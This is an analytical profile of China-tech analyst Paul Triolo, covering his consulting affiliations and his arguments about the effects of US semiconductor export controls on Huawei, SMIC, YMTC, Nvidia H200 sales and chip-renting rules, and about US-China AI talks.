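DigiChina's 2025 forum identified Triolo only as an Asia Society fellow, as does his author page at American Affairs, a journal that has published his essays on China's chip industry. The UK Parliament listed him under CSIS when he gave evidence to a committee in London in November 2023. At the time of the hearing and the forum, he was working on these subjects for Albright Stonebridge Group, but neither label showed that he advised AI companies for a living.

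Triolo has also taken part in Track 2 dialogues with China, which are talks between experts and former officials rather than serving diplomats. The Cairo Review and the University of California San Diego both list the subjects as semiconductors, export controls, AI and data governance. Their wording is nearly identical, so they probably share a source. Neither names a dialogue, a date or a Chinese participant. Webster used to run such dialogues at Yale, but no public source links Triolo to those.

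He had contacts in China well before then. In the 2018 paper, he and Goodrich cited conversations with Chinese officials and company staff when they reported that no major Chinese AI company appeared to be training systems on data about EU citizens.

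## Albright Stonebridge Group since 2022: advising companies and arguing about chip controls

Triolo moved to Albright Stonebridge Group (ASG) at the start of 2022, and his deputy at Eurasia Group went with him. On 31 January, the firm announced three senior hires for its Washington office. ASG's *Welcoming Xiaoqing Boynton, Paul Triolo, and Kevin Allison* (2022) gives Triolo's title as senior vice president for China and technology policy lead. Allison became a vice president covering Europe, Eurasia and technology policy. Boynton returned to the firm from a biotechnology trade association.

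Triolo was still a senior vice president when Kuo interviewed him in December 2025. By about July 2026 he was a partner, according to *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, an AI Proem podcast interview with Grace Shao.

In 2022 the firm was called Dentons Global Advisors-Albright Stonebridge Group (ASG) and was part of an advisory group with ties to the law firm Dentons. The group now calls itself DGA Group. In its biography of Triolo, the phrase "a founding member of DGA Group" describes ASG, not Triolo. ASG already belonged to the group when he arrived.

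The biography names none of his clients. Triolo told Shao that he works with companies "across the AI stack", from chips to finished models. He also helps companies with Chinese export licences for rare earths. ASG runs exercises in which companies practise responding to a Taiwan crisis that disrupts their supplies but falls short of war.

### Controls on a whole country

The measures of 2019 and 2020 targeted Huawei. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the machinery for making advanced chips to buyers anywhere in China, and limited the help Americans could give Chinese chipmakers. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply data to AI processors. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the approach a "small yard and high fence",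 meaning strict protection for a few technologies.

Triolo has followed the results of the chip controls in essays for American Affairs, the first on the controls of Trump's first term. He also writes a Substack newsletter, AI Decrypted. His evidence is often hard to check. In CSIS's *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, a companion to his early 2024 essay, he wrote that the subject had become much more sensitive since 2021. Several important points in the essay that followed come from unnamed people in the industry.

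### How Chinese firms regrouped

Triolo begins his argument with the period before the controls, when Chinese companies bought foreign technology whenever it was better. Senior Huawei officials told him that if they could have kept using Android, they would not have built their own phone operating system, HarmonyOS, which cost a great deal and earned no money.

Losing TSMC in 2020 had a similar effect on Huawei's chips. Triolo reported in his late 2024 essay *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* that Huawei set up a manufacturing subsidiary, invested in chip factories, recruited equipment engineers and began acquiring packaging and testing plants. He thought Beijing had chosen the company to lead the industry's efforts. An unnamed observer he quoted said the state planning agency had given Huawei "a blank check".

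The memory maker YMTC followed a similar course. After the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in December 2022, it launched a series of code-named projects, starting with "Wudang Mountain", to remove American machines from its production lines. It worked closely with the Chinese toolmaker Naura to replace equipment from Lam Research and Applied Materials. Huawei's 2024 phone, the Pura 70, probably used YMTC's memory, while the previous year's Mate 60 had probably used stockpiled South Korean chips.

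Software has been harder to replace. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools and libraries they have used for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less familiar to them. Companies showing Huawei-based services at a Shanghai conference in 2025 told Triolo privately that the hardware was hard to work with. A year later he thought the gap was closing, partly because DeepSeek's engineers, who can program chips directly without CUDA, were helping Huawei. Triolo has used CUDA himself, installing it at home to run a DeepSeek model on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that the United States won't let Nvidia sell to China.

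He concludes that comparing single chips is inadequate because Huawei can make up for weaker processors with more memory, better packaging and fast optical links between them. Huawei also plans to stack circuits in three dimensions, which it says will give it the equivalent of a 1.5-nanometre process by 2030. Triolo told Shao that the timing was still uncertain.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Beijing was spending heavily on chips well before October 2022, as Triolo had written in 2018 and 2020. His case is strongest where the timing is specific, as with YMTC, which started its projects after the listing. It is weaker as an explanation of China's overall drive for self-sufficiency.

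### The cost to American suppliers

Triolo thinks much of the harm from the controls has fallen on American toolmakers. The 2022 rules made them withdraw their staff from advanced Chinese factories, but their machines stayed behind. According to Triolo, Japanese and Chinese competitors then got access to the machines and learned from them. He told Shao that Naura and other Chinese toolmakers now compete abroad, and that some have qualified as suppliers to TSMC, Intel and Micron, which would have been "inconceivable in 2022". He gave no sales figures, so the size of the loss is unclear. In August 2024, several members of Congress told the Commerce Department in a letter that the controls had put some toolmakers into a "death spiral".

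He also counts China's retaliation as a drawback of the controls. Beijing has restricted exports of gallium, germanium, graphite and, since April 2025, heavy rare earths and the magnets made from them. Chipmakers need some of these materials too. For instance, yttrium lines the chambers where they etch circuits. Triolo calls rare earths a real choke point that will take ten years to undo, whereas he thinks Chinese engineers can work around American chip technology.

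Triolo's argument that US chip controls led to China's rare-earth controls is only partly convincing. China announced the April 2025 rare-earth restrictions two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the trade war was the more immediate cause.

### Selling the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, an AI chip one generation older than Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US Treasury. Kuo said he had not seen anyone change their mind about export controls as a result.

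Triolo told Kuo that the sales would let some Chinese developers keep training and running models on American technology for a while. He called it "hyperbole" to claim that the sales would give China a strategic advantage, since the H200, though better than what most Chinese companies had, was well short of Nvidia's best.

The formal rule, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 15 January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided there was enough supply for American buyers. The rule also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. By July, Triolo expected about ten Chinese companies to get up to 200,000 H200s between them.

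The sales are a partial test of his theory. If the controls pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips, relaxing them should slow that shift. Tang and Tran (2026) found no sign of this in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology. They thought the H200s would ease China's shortage of computing power in the short term but would not change its effort to build its own chips and software.

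Triolo attributes this to uncertainty. An American company can plan to replace its H200s with Blackwells and then with the generation after that, but a Chinese company doesn't know what Washington will allow next, so it has to keep investing in Huawei. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for selling. If Chinese buyers would come back only after a lasting change of policy, approving one chip gives them extra computing power and wins little loyalty.

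### Whether the controls bind

When Shao asked whether the controls had worked, Triolo said it depended on the goal. If the goal was to stop China from making processors as good as Nvidia's, he said, "of course it worked". But he thinks the real goal was to slow China's progress on AI models, and that the controls have been much less successful at that. He put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months.

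His account of SMIC shows how much the controls still limit the company, which has to use older lithography machines. He said that more than 90% of the phone chips it makes on them work, but that the share is much lower for AI processors, which are larger and denser. In the 2024 essay, he estimated that the yield for one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips had risen from about 20% to 40% within months, enough for roughly a million Ascend chips a year.

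Demand for SMIC's advanced capacity has grown faster than supply. Huawei used to get most of it, but now chip start-ups, internet companies such as Alibaba, and AI developers all want a share. Triolo heard in China that SMIC had promised one start-up a certain number of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, and then reduced the allocation when a large internet company offered more money. He expected SMIC to add a lot of capacity within six months, perhaps doubling it. But the competition for that capacity suggests that Chinese companies can't easily buy better foreign chips.

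The small gap between models is also weaker evidence against the controls than it looks. Chinese developers have trained models on Nvidia chips that they stockpiled, rented abroad or obtained illegally. The gap therefore reflects controls with large loopholes, and people who favour strict controls see it as a reason to tighten them. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

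The evidence on smuggling has since moved in their favour. In 2024 Triolo wrote that the number of Nvidia chips diverted to China appeared small and was unlikely to meet developers' need for tens of thousands at a time. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips. That is around a million chips if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. Diversion is no longer minor, though Triolo may have been right when he wrote.

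*Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that the United States should focus on working with its partners to keep critical chipmaking tools from China, because the tools are militarily important. Some of Triolo's own evidence supports this approach, since it suggests that controls work better when allies join in. SMIC's yields are poor largely because the Dutch government blocked the sale of ASML's best machine, and American toolmakers lost business partly because Japanese rivals could stay in the Chinese market. Triolo objects that China would still eventually get around the controls. In 2024 he thought it might be mass-producing chips with its own extreme ultraviolet machines by 2027.

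Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes a position between the two. He thinks controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, so he would keep targeted restrictions and invest more in innovation at home. Triolo could accept much of that. He objects mainly to the breadth of the controls and to what he sees as officials' failure to properly assess their downsides.

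### Renting chips abroad

In July 2026 Triolo pointed out that Chinese companies could still train models on restricted chips in data centres in Japan and Southeast Asia. He was unsure whether Washington would close that loophole over the next year.

Sales of such chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had required a licence since 2023, and on 31 May BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied wherever those subsidiaries operated, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Renting was treated differently, because since 2009 the bureau had taken the view that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

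A new rule narrowed that exemption on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 units each, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Companies have 90 days to comply with some of the requirements.

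BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also extends chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but makes an exception for American companies. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. It formally repeals the Biden administration's worldwide framework for AI chip exports, which Triolo had criticised and the government never enforced.

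By December 2026, Washington was letting China buy a fairly capable chip while making it harder to rent better ones. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note of 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and strictly enforcing the controls, and predicts a compromise between the two. That would leave Chinese companies with the uncertainty that Triolo says drives them to Huawei.

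### The AI race and talks with China

The value of a short delay depends on how AI develops. Rhodium puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, at the centre of the debate about controls. If that process widens an early lead, a delay of even a few months could be valuable.

Triolo doubts that any country will suddenly gain a decisive advantage in AI. He expects AI to improve gradually, and thinks cheap models that are good enough for most uses matter more than a narrow lead in the most advanced ones. In January 2025 he and Alvin Graylin, a former executive at the electronics company HTC, argued in MIT Technology Review that nobody could win a US-China AI race. But he told Shao that recursive self-improvement had already begun in a limited form, and that researchers at the leading companies were worried about it. He did not explain why self-improvement would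 be fast enough to be dangerous but too slow to give the leader a decisive advantage.

His greater fear is that a race would prevent the two governments from dealing with shared dangers, such as criminals or terrorists using AI to attack computer systems. Events in 2026 made this seem more urgent to him. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were unusually good at finding software flaws. According to the analyst Chris McGuire, speaking to ChinaTalk, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter in June restricting foreigners' access to a model. The government later allowed Fable's release. Triolo thought the episode showed how unprepared officials were, although people in the industry had expected such abilities.

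Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing that spring to start talks on AI, and Triolo called the talks "humanity's last chance" to bring the problem under control. He wanted a minimal agreement on how to test and release the most capable models, and later a neutral international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thought the private sector would have to lead because governments have too few technical experts. He saw no prospect of a pause in development, since neither side would agree to one or know when to end it.

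Triolo believes that the chip controls make such an agreement harder by increasing distrust. But the two presidents agreed to talks while most of the controls were in force. During the Cold War, the United States also signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union despite restricting technology sales to it for decades. Triolo expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side. Four months later, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule on renting chips.

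### His clients' interests

ASG advises companies that gain or lose from the rules Triolo criticises. He is open about this in general terms: he mentioned his clients several times in the conversation with Shao, and both Shao and Kuo introduced him with his ASG title. But his American Affairs essays list only his Asia Society affiliation. Without a client list, outsiders can't tell which of his arguments would benefit ASG's clients.

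Triolo's clients probably have differing interests. Toolmakers and chip designers lose Chinese sales because of the controls, while some American AI developers welcome limits on their Chinese competitors. Complicated rules also bring business to firms that explain them, so ASG might lose work if Washington took his advice. He made much the same case in 2018, when he worked for Eurasia Group and often advised investors.

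His client work affects how far readers can rely on some of his claims. It gives him knowledge of factories, licences and supply chains that few other commentators have, and he told Shao that he always tries to come back to what is happening to businesses "on the ground". But he also hears a lot from companies that bear the costs of the controls. The national security benefits are harder to see from that position, and he says much less about them. His claims about damage to American toolmakers therefore need support from sales figures or other evidence beyond the industry's own complaints.
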